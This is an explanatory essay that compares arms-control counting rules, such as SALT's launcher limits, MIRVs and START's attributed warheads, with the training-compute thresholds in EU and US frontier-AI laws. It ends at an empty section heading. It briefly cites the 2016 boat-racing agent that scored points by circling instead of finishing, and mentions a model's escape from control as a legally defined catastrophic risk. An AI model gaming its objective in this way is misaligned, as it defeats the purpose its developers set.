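# Arms control counting rules and what they teach about thresholds for frontier AI

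## What a counting rule does, and where AI rules draw their lines today

A counting rule, a term from arms control, is the part of a treaty or law that sets which items a limit covers and how much each adds to the total. Governments that want to limit battleships, missiles or warheads must first agree on what a battleship is, whether a ship under repair still counts toward the fleet limit, and whether a missile with room for ten warheads but only three on board counts as three or ten. Over the past century, states have argued about such wording for years at a time, and more than once they have built weapons to get around it.

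Laws on artificial intelligence now contain similar rules. The European Union and three US states have put special duties on developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. To separate these models from the rest, legislators used the amount of computation that goes into training a model. The threshold is the amount at which duties begin, and developers may train as many frontier models as they like. Many arms treaties do cap a total, so lessons from one field don't automatically apply to the other. But drafters in both fields face much the same problem of defining what a rule covers.

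### The three parts of a limit

Two neighbouring countries that fear each other's artillery sign a treaty limiting each to 100 heavy guns. No inspector could apply that limit, although it sounds complete.

They first need a definition, such as "a heavy gun is a gun whose barrel is more than 150 millimetres wide." Without one, each army would decide for itself which of its guns were heavy, and would decide in its own favour. AI companies would face a similar problem under a law that used the term "frontier model" without defining it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, says that some firms would do more than the law requires out of caution, while others would accidentally do too little and face punishment.

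Then they need a rule for counting. One of the countries owns 30 vehicles that carry a single barrel and 60 that carry two. If each vehicle counts as one gun, the country has 90 and complies with the treaty, but if each barrel counts, it has 150 and must scrap 50. The definition doesn't settle which count to use, since everyone agrees that these are heavy guns. Countries can also dispute whether to count guns that are in storage, under repair or without ammunition, so the treaty has to cover each case.

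A numerical limit has a clear meaning only once the parties agree on what to count. If each vehicle carries at most two barrels, a limit of 100 allows up to 200 barrels when the parties count vehicles, but only 100 when they count barrels. A government that gets the counting rule it wants may have little reason to fight over the number.

### Proxies and their two errors

Each country fears shells landing on its towns. The treaty uses barrel width as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that danger, because an inspector can check it with a ruler. Lawyers call a rule overinclusive when it catches harmless items and underinclusive when it misses dangerous ones. A rule can easily be both, as this treaty is. It covers a 300-millimetre siege gun that has stood in a museum courtyard for eighty years, but misses a new 149-millimetre gun that fires farther and faster than anything the negotiators had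 seen. Lowering the threshold to 140 millimetres to include the new gun would also cover many old ones that neither country fears.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, also from the Institute for Law and AI, gives a general account of these errors. It calls a rule "misspecified" if it relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. The word comes from AI research, where developers often give a system a measurable goal in place of the one they have in mind. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI rewarded an AI agent for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, assuming that points would go with finishing the course quickly. The agent learned that it could score more by driving in tight circles, repeatedly collecting the same bonuses and crashing into other boats, and it never finished. In law, the drafters' purpose is like winning the race, and the text of the rule is like the points. When courts and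 agencies apply the text, the result can miss that purpose, as the circling boat did.

A rule can rely on a rough proxy without being misspecified. The article borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer: a speed limit of 55 miles an hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more consistently than an instruction to drive safely. It also uses H.L.A. Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in a park. If the park authority wants to spare visitors from diesel fumes, the ban is overinclusive, because many vehicles do not burn diesel. If it wants to stop loud music, the ban is underinclusive, because people can use loudspeakers without a vehicle. The wording is the same in both cases, so whether the rule is a good one depends on its purpose, which the wording does not state.

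The article gives real cases of both errors. In 2011 Nevada passed the first US law on driverless cars, but its definition of an autonomous vehicle also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 had the opposite flaw. Congress meant it to collect royalties on digital copying equipment, but its definitions left out recordings on computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act didn't cover the device. The judges followed the Act's plain wording even though they acknowledged that this would gut it.

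The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars its parties from placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing one circuit. The weapon was legal if "in orbit" is read to require a full circuit, and it could approach the United States from outside the coverage of American early-warning radar. The United States widened that coverage, and in 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to wording that named fractional orbital missiles. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes this episode somewhat inconsistently. In one passage the phrase "in orbit" is underinclusive from the start, and in another the treaty was well specified until new technology made it inadequate. The difference matters because careful drafting can prevent the first kind of failure, but only later revision can repair the second.

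### Counting operations

The proxy in most AI laws is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article from the same institute, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP per second would be its speed.

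Nobody counts the operations one by one. A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its training text comes cut up into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers usually estimate the total as:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The training procedure then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes roughly twice as many operations, or four more. The estimate leaves out some smaller computations. For models that use only some of their parameters on any given token, the estimate counts only the parameters in use.

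Training a hypothetical model with 140 billion parameters (1.4 × 10^11) on 12 trillion tokens of text (1.2 × 10^13) would take 1.008 × 10^25 operations, which is six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. On 10,000 chips that each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the run would take about 29 days.

That total is just above 10^25, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. If the developer had stopped at 11.9 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.996 × 10^24, just below the threshold. Probably no test could tell the two models apart. To reach 10^26, the threshold in American state laws, a developer would need to train something like a 500-billion-parameter model on 34 trillion tokens.

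*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives several reasons for basing a threshold on training compute. Every model needs compute to train, and more of it goes with better performance, although the relation is much less smooth for abilities that matter in the world than for technical measures of error. A developer can estimate the amount in advance, and an outsider can verify it afterwards. Large amounts cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. The advance estimate is probably the most important advantage, because a legislator who wants duties to start when training starts has no finished model to test. The paper still recommends compute only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and it warns that compute does not track every risk.

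### The lines in December 2026

The 10^26 threshold first entered policy through President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Until the Commerce Department could write its own definition, the order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. No model then on the market had crossed 10^26, which was roughly five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. A month later xAI released Grok 3, the first model above the line, according to the Center for Data Innovation's August 2026 overview, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

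States kept using the order's number after the order ended. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, had used it, but the governor vetoed the bill. California's SB 53 used the number again and became law in September 2025. New York enacted its RAISE Act that December. As first passed, the RAISE Act also set a floor of $100 million in computing costs and covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points out that the three laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. This covers practically every major developer in the world. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts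 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. In late October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still treated all three as the laws that govern frontier models in the United States.

The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for any of these definitions. The history fits that judgement, since legislators appear to have kept the 10^26 threshold because earlier drafters had used it and because firms prefer one threshold to several. Those reasons have little to do with the point at which models become dangerous.

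Members of Congress have used the same figure in their drafts. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill adds two tiers for bigger companies and would stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what that clause targets.

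Under the Trump administration's 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their ability in cyber operations. The order contains no compute figure, and developers take part voluntarily.

| Rule | Standing | Line | Test for heavier duties | Source |
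|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Law since 2024 | 10^25 operations, as a presumption the developer can rebut | Crossing the line itself brings the heavier duties | Center for Data Innovation |
| California SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | Crowell & Moring |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted December 2025, amended March 2026 | 10^26 operations | As in California | Center for Data Innovation |
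| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; first duties from January 2027, safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | Davis Wright Tremaine; Crowell & Moring |
| Great American AI Act | House discussion draft | 10^26 operations | Follows California's wording | Center for Data Innovation |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, introduced July 2026 | 10^26 operations | Over 36 months: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development; a further tier at $5 billion and $10 billion | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
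| Executive order of 2026 | In effect, voluntary | No compute figure; the NSA director decides | None | White House |

A Senate draft would put a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A separate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require government testing for developers above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

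The European threshold of 10^25 already covered existing models when legislators adopted it, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas no model had reached the American threshold of 10^26 in 2023. The thresholds also differ in legal effect. European law presumes that a model above 10^25 poses systemic risk, but the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The American state laws make 10^26 part of the definition of a frontier model, so a developer above it cannot avoid the classification by showing that its model is harmless. The European approach openly treats compute as a proxy and lets developers correct one of its two errors, the inclusion of models that don't pose the risk, but each contested case requires an argument about capability.

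AI companies also set their own thresholds. Some are based on what a model can do, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, and others on how much it can do without human direction. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish a safety framework that includes their capability thresholds.

The Illinois law shows how different the proxy is from the danger, because it defines both. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model's escape from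 the control of its developer or user. None of these incidents is defined by the amount of computation used in training. The bill sets that threshold separately, by defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those for later fine-tuning. A foundation model is one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks.

The generality requirement leaves a gap that changing the compute threshold would not close. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for drug research. When researchers reversed its goal and had it look for the most toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical warfare agents and new compounds with a predicted toxicity as high or higher. Such a specialised tool is not a foundation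 model, so it would fall outside the Illinois definition even at 10^27 operations, and tools like it need far less than that. The gap would matter more under the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but not a model that fails the definition. The 2023 executive order partly addressed the gap with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act's definition all omit that threshold.

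## Choosing the unit: launchers, warheads, models or companies

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Interim Agreement, better known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, was meant to last five years while negotiators worked on a fuller agreement. It counted launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that fire missiles, but not warheads. By the end of the 1970s, both countries had multiplied their warheads while the launcher limits were in place.

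### What satellites could count

The agreement's text, reproduced with an official commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), left each side to verify the other's compliance by "national technical means", meaning satellites and other sensors that work from outside a country's territory. Both sides promised not to interfere with these sensors or deliberately hide things from them. Satellite images took the place of inspectors on the ground, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022).

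Launchers became the unit largely because satellites could see them. A silo is a large fixed structure that a satellite can photograph during construction, but a satellite cannot see how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone. To check a limit on deployed warheads, inspectors would have had to visit the missiles, and the Soviet Union rejected such visits as too intrusive, as Kieninger recounts in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016).

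The agreement set no number for land-based missiles. It barred both sides from starting to build fixed launchers after 1 July 1972, so each kept what it had, and the Soviet figure was an estimate. A protocol set numbers for submarines, where a country could exceed its starting level only by scrapping an equal number of older launchers.

| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
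| Submarine launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

Even launcher counts were disputed. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in March 1973 that American intelligence estimated the Soviet Union had 42 modern missile submarines, finished or under construction (NATO, *Published Material Related to Nuclear Defence*, 1973). The Soviet Union claimed 48, because its factories were already making large sections of submarines elsewhere. The delegations also failed to agree on what made a missile "heavy", although one article depended on the term, and the United States announced its own definition. The agreement did not cover bombers, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes, or missiles on mobile launchers.

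### One silo, three warheads

Until 1970, the number of launchers was a good guide to the number of American warheads. The United States had 1,710 launchers and about 1,700 missile warheads that it could aim separately. The numbers differ by ten because ten missiles carried radio transmitters instead of warheads, to send launch orders during a war. A launcher rule counted them like any other missile.

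MIRVs broke the link. The term stands for several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target. The first Minuteman III, a land-based missile with up to three such warheads, went on alert in August 1970, and by July 1975 there were 550, according to Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*. The arithmetic is short:

550 launchers × 1 warhead = 550 warheads

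550 launchers × 3 warheads = 1,650 warheads

The Air Force had added 1,100 warheads without building any new silos. With the older Minuteman IIs, 440 of them armed, and 54 Titans, the land-based force had 2,144 warheads in the same 1,054 silos.

The change at sea was larger. The Navy planned to convert 31 of its 41 missile submarines, each with 16 launch tubes, to the Poseidon missile. According to the Naval Submarine League, each Poseidon could carry ten warheads, which gives 4,960 warheads on 496 launchers. The other ten submarines kept 160 Polaris missiles, whose warheads could not be aimed separately, so analysts often count each missile as one warhead. The total for land and sea was about 7,260 warheads, more than four times the number before MIRVs, while the number of launchers stayed at 1,710.

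The Soviet Union followed in 1974. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), which draws on Soviet archives, shows that its new missiles carried four, six or eight warheads each, and that by 1978–79 it had almost 500 of these missiles with more than 3,000 warheads in total. Norris and Cochran put all Soviet strategic warheads, including those on bombers, at 2,550 at the end of 1972, 6,700 at the end of 1979 and 11,540 at the end of 1989. The launcher limit did restrain launchers, as the number of modern Soviet silos in Podvig's figures levelled off at about 1,400 from 1976.

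Such warhead totals are less certain than they look. Norris and Cochran give 5,517 Soviet warheads for the end of 1978, while the Pentagon's public figure for 1 January 1979 was 5,000. Nobody outside the Soviet Union knew how many warheads each missile carried, so Norris and Cochran assumed either the most it could carry or the number a treaty assigned to it.

MIRVs also changed what a surprise attack might achieve, because one missile could now threaten several silos while being only a single target itself. In the late 1970s American analysts warned that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90 percent of America's land-based missiles by firing only 210 of its own. With ten warheads on each missile, that was two for nearly every American silo. But Soviet missiles were less accurate than American intelligence believed, and Podvig finds that they barely reached the predicted capability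 in 1991. By then the United States had built new missiles, partly because of this fear.

### Why negotiators left MIRVs out

The negotiators knew MIRVs were coming. The United States flew its first test in August 1968, more than a year before the talks opened. MIRVs were intended partly to overwhelm the missile defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, wanted to ban both MIRVs and missile defences under a plan called "Stop Where We Are". In mid-1969 he warned that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency forecast that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on its largest missile by 1978. The Soviet Union deployed the first ten such missiles in 1974.

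Smith's plan to ban testing also addressed the problem of inspection. Radar and satellites can detect test flights, so inspectors would not need to visit silos, provided the ban began before the tests were complete. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven tests of its land-based MIRV and planned 21 more over the following year. President Nixon refused to let Smith propose the plan to the Soviets.

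In April 1970 both governments proposed bans on MIRVs, missiles that carry several independently targeted warheads. The American proposal would have banned testing and deployment but not production, and it required inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment but not testing, with no inspections. Since the Americans had nearly finished testing and the Soviets had not begun, each proposal would mainly have held back the other side. Kieninger concludes that the White House added inspections because it knew Moscow would refuse them.

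Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, reaches a similar view in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016). He calls verification concerns "hardly decisive" and says that hard-liners in both capitals wanted the freedom to build MIRVs. A committee of official advisers had told the administration that it could monitor a flight-test ban without inspectors.

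Still, there was a serious case for MIRVs. The Soviet Union was producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the talks. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, later wrote that MIRVs were the only feasible response, because they were cheap and many in Congress were hostile to defence spending. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told senators in June 1972 that the agreement confined competition to technology, where the United States had the advantage. The United States kept that advantage roughly until the Soviet Union finished its own MIRVs.

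In July 1970 Kissinger sent Nixon a memo on the threat that Soviet MIRVs would pose to American silos. The Senate also made its concern plain, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger the Revisionist* points out. The record therefore doesn't support the suggestion of an oversight in Kissinger's later remarks, which Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) collects. He said in 1974 that he wished he had considered "the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully", and in 1979 he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off without the weapon.

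William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs "a truly fateful decision" that harmed American security. He also doubted that Nixon could have persuaded first the Pentagon and then Moscow to accept both a MIRV ban and tight limits on missile defence. He may be right, in which case launchers were the best unit available. But the reliance on satellites explains only why the agreement counted launchers, not why it left MIRVs unrestricted, since a ban on testing them would have relied on much the same sensors. The later SALT II and START treaties assigned each missile type a fixed number of warheads.

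### Five units for AI

AI laws mostly count the training run. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that this unit is practical because a frontier run takes months and needs a large share of a company's computers. Only a few companies can manage one, perhaps once or twice a year, so a government can ask for notice beforehand. This unit misses everything outside the run, including better methods that need less computation and whatever people later do with the model.

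A rule can instead apply to the finished model. The 2026 executive order does this by testing models for cyber ability. Such a rule can cover a small model with a dangerous skill, which a compute threshold would miss. But there is nothing to test until training is well under way. The rule also has to define when a changed model counts as a new one, since developers update their models often and customers adapt them further.

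Entity-based regulation puts the duties on the developer. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for it in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that much of the risk comes from what a company does as a whole, including with models it never releases, and that a definition tied to individual models quickly goes out of date as techniques change. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly sorts countries into those with recognised nuclear weapons and those that must not acquire them, and gives each group its own duties.

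A developer-based rule misses anyone who gets a powerful model without being a large developer, such as a thief or a customer who runs somebody else's model on a huge scale. Its coverage also depends on how it measures size. The state laws use annual revenue to decide who has the heavier duties, so a start-up with $5 billion from investors but no revenue yet would escape those duties, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

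A spending threshold would cover that start-up. Spending combines training, failed experiments, staff and the cost of running models in one figure that accountants already know how to audit. The FRONTIER Act uses a spending test for its higher tiers but pairs it with a revenue test, so a company with no sales would still stay out of them. Spending is also an imperfect proxy, because the same computation costs different amounts depending on who owns the chips, and a government laboratory may not pay market prices.

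The last candidate is the chip cluster, a group of linked computers in a data center. President Biden's 2023 order used it alongside the training threshold, requiring reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second each. Such a cluster would take 29 days to reach 10^26 operations at 40 percent of its peak. Belfield favours reports on large data centers, and would give access to advanced chips only to those who accept oversight. Of the five units, the cluster is the most like a silo, because it is big, expensive and fixed in place. But as with a silo, it is hard to tell from outside what is inside, and a building used to train a dangerous model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. A developer can also divide a training run among several smaller sites.

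A law can combine these units, as the state laws already do by pairing a training threshold with a revenue test. Combining units helps only if they miss different cases. Training compute and spending, for example, both miss a model that is cheap to train but has a dangerous skill.

### Copies, and the computation that runs them

The closest AI counterpart to an extra warhead on a launcher is an extra copy of a model. A threshold on training compute counts a model once, however many copies run and for however long. None of the state thresholds includes inference compute, which is the computation a trained model uses when it runs.

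In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science, September 2026), which is about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of uninterrupted work for one agent. Training compute would have been the same if OpenAI had run only one agent.

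All that work may have needed little computation compared with training. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training on that token takes. Suppose each agent used a model with 500 billion parameters and wrote 50 tokens a second. All the agents together would then have used about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, roughly a six-hundredth of the 10^26 threshold. These figures are illustrative, not OpenAI's. Agents also read a lot of text, which takes more computation, but even a hundred times as many operations would be well below the threshold.

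Researchers have measured how much running a model for longer can improve its results. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found that a model solved 15.9 percent of a set of real software repairs with one attempt at each, and 56 percent when it had 250 attempts at each and only one had to succeed. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that a small model with extra inference compute could beat one 14 times larger on moderately difficult mathematics problems. On the hardest problems, extra training helped more than extra inference compute.

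Those experiments are old by AI standards, but as they suggest, many attempts still help most when there is a way to pick out the good one. Software has automatic tests, and a computer could check the Navier–Stokes proof. Breaking into a computer system offers the same kind of feedback, because an attack either works or fails. A new pathogen offers much less, since somebody has to make and test it in a laboratory. Inference compute therefore probably widens the gap in training thresholds more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

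The comparison with MIRVs fails in several ways. A missile can lift only so many warheads, while the number of copies of a model that an operator can run depends on how many chips it can get. Ten thousand agents don't do ten thousand times the useful work of one, because they repeat each other's efforts. MIRVs also took years of test flights that the other side could watch, whereas copying a file takes no such preparation.

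The legal effect also differs. SALT I capped launchers, so adding warheads was the main way to expand an arsenal. AI laws impose duties rather than caps, and the developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has the same duties whether it runs one copy or a million. The clearest gap is that a developer could avoid these duties by stopping training at 9 × 10^25 operations and using inference compute to make up some of the difference. Above the threshold, the problem is that testing one agent may reveal little about how thousands work together.

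Adding inference compute to the training total would not close the gap. A popular chatbot of the same assumed size, writing a trillion tokens a day, would take about four hours to use as much computation as the 10,000 agents, mostly on harmless requests. A better measure might be the computation an operator devotes to a single task. This would distinguish many agents working on one research task from a chatbot serving many customers, although operators could split one task into many and would have to report the figure themselves.

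### Whether software can be counted

McNamara (2024) argues in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that governments can track the chips that train AI models, much as they track weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. A sceptic could reject the whole comparison between nuclear weapons and AI because nuclear weapons are hard to reproduce, while many AI technologies are easy to replicate once someone has invented them. McNamara accepts this difference and offers chip tracking as his reply.

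Belfield adds that each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. The paper also describes a possible training run in 2030 that would need tens of millions of today's chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. A run that size would be hard to hide, but the argument depends on progress continuing to require ever larger runs. Belfield says it would weaken if developers found much more efficient methods or learned to spread training across many sites.

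Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, also thinks chips can be counted, at least for training that uses thousands of specialised ones. He argues that, with enough preparation, the problems of verification would be no worse than those overcome in nuclear treaties. But parties to the early nuclear treaties could count silos from satellite photographs. A photograph of a data center does not show which chips are inside or what they are doing, so inspectors or devices on the chips would have to provide that information.

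Counting chips is a good answer to half of the objection. At the efficiency assumed for training, 10,000 agents like those in the example would need about 1,250 chips, and in practice perhaps ten times as many. Governments could count that many chips, though the number is far below the roughly 100,000 in the 2023 order's cluster threshold. The model, however, has 500 billion parameters at two bytes each, so it takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief could run a single copy on one or two servers, which a count of large data centers would miss. Counting chips can therefore limit dangers that require thousands of agents, but it offers little protection where one copy is enough, as when a model explains how to make a weapon.

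## What each item counts as: attributed warheads and cumulative computation

Once negotiators have chosen a unit, they still have to decide how much each item adds to the total. Inspectors can count what is there. Where they can't look, the parties can use attribution, which means giving every item of a kind the same number and accepting that it will often be wrong. The nuclear treaties after SALT I used both methods, and each method encouraged governments to build or load their forces in particular ways. AI laws count the computation that went into a model, and the total is harder to work out when a second company continues the training or copies the result.

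### Once tested, always counted

SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna in June 1979 but the US Senate never ratified, still limited launchers and set no total for warheads. It allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Within that total, it also limited launchers for missiles with MIRVs to 1,200, of which no more than 820 could be on land.

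Satellite images could not show which silos held MIRVed missiles, so the treaty counted missiles by type. Under the text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, a single flight test with two or more independently aimed warheads meant that every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, including any that carried only one warhead. The same rule applied to launchers. Negotiators called this "once MIRVed, all MIRVed", as Lowenthal (1982) explained to Congress in *The START Proposal*.

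The rule was hardest on the Soviet Union at two missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Iklé told Kissinger in 1976 that the fields had 180 launchers, all of the kind built for the SS-19, a missile with up to six warheads. Some held SS-19s and others the older SS-11, which had no MIRVs, and American intelligence had no hard evidence of how many held each. Soviet negotiators said most of the missiles there had no MIRVs and asked for special treatment.

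The final treaty counted every launcher in both fields as MIRVed. If the Soviet description was true and still accurate in 1979, at least 91 launchers counted against the MIRV limit without holding a MIRVed missile. That is more than a tenth of the 820 MIRVed launchers the Soviet Union could have on land. Moscow probably preferred this to rebuilding the silos or letting Americans look inside them.

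An owner could escape some of these presumptions, but it bore the burden of proof and had to change the hardware in a way that satellites could see. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft, a heavy bomber type, as tankers, and it agreed to give them visible features showing that they could not serve as bombers.

A separate clause limited each type of missile to the highest number of warheads it had carried in a test. This was ten for the Soviet SS-18, fourteen for the American Poseidon and seven for the Minuteman III. In service, Minuteman IIIs carried no more than three, and the United States promised not to exceed that number.

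These numbers were ceilings for each missile, but Lowenthal worked out what would happen if a later treaty used them as counts. The 550 Minuteman IIIs would count as 3,850 warheads instead of 1,650, even if no one added a warhead. President Reagan was then proposing a limit of 2,500 warheads on land-based missiles. At seven warheads each, the United States could have kept 357 Minuteman IIIs and no other land-based missiles. Lowenthal also foresaw that a country would have an incentive to load each missile with as many warheads as the treaty counted it as carrying.

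### A warhead as a unit of account

The 1991 START I treaty allowed each side 6,000 warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on missiles. For missile types already in service, the parties agreed on how many warheads each missile would count as carrying and listed the numbers in an annex, such as three for the Minuteman III. A US government commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, explains that a warhead in this treaty "is not a physical object, but a unit of account".

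New missile types counted at the highest number tested, which created an obvious opening. A country could test a large missile with two warheads, receive a count of two and add more later. START I closed this off partly by watching how missiles behaved in tests. If a missile went through the manoeuvre of releasing a warhead, that counted as a warhead even when nothing came off. In most cases the treaty also set a minimum based on the payload a missile could lift:

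minimum count = 40% of payload weight ÷ weight of the lightest warhead tested, rounded down

The rule assumed that warheads make up 40 percent of a missile's payload, so a missile with a payload of 1,100 kilograms and warheads of 100 kilograms each would count as carrying at least four. Modern missiles use about half their payload for warheads, but the Soviet Union insisted on the lower figure because some of its designs were less efficient.

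Bomber weapons counted for less than missile warheads. Soviet negotiators wanted them to count equally, but the American negotiator Edward Rowny recalled that the Americans refused because their bombers had to get past Soviet air defences. Bombers are also poor weapons for a surprise attack because they take eight to ten hours to reach their targets, compared with 15 to 30 minutes for missiles (Brookings, 2016).

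The compromise appears in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although it could carry up to 20. Each of the first 180 such Soviet bombers counted as eight, although it could carry up to 16. Any further bombers counted at full capacity. A bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one, whatever its load. For the cruise missiles alone, the discount could hide:

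150 × (20 − 10) = 1,500 American weapons

180 × (16 − 8) = 1,440 Soviet weapons

The near match probably made the discount easier for Moscow to accept, along with the full count for any extra bombers.

In *U.S. Strategic Forces Under the Prospective START Treaty*, a study written for the US Air Force during the negotiations, Scouras (1991) called the bomber rules "loopholes" and designed forces to exploit them. One of these forces had 197 bombers with 16 bombs or short-range missiles each, and 95 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each. Together they would carry about 5,000 weapons but count as 1,147. The rule the Soviet side wanted would have counted them as 2,097.

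Scouras advised keeping the B-1 bomber as a bomb carrier, even if that meant buying fewer of the new B-2s, because of how the B-1 would be counted. It would count as one warhead if it carried 16 bombs, but as ten if it carried 22 cruise missiles.

START I was much stricter about removing warheads from missiles, because a country can put them back. Each side could get credit for removing at most 1,250 warheads. If a country removed more than two from a missile, it had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and install a new one. The Minuteman III needed a new platform for any reduction.

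The Soviet Union said it had already cut its SS-N-18 submarine missile from seven warheads to three and destroyed the old platforms. The treaty counted each missile as carrying three warheads, but subtracted the other four from the Soviet allowance of 1,250.

A country got no credit for removing warheads beyond what these rules recognized. According to Pifer (2010), in *New START*, the United States had more than 5,900 attributed warheads in July 2009 but only about 2,200 deployed. Russia had almost 3,900 attributed and perhaps 2,600 or 2,700 deployed.

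### Real warheads on missiles, one per bomber

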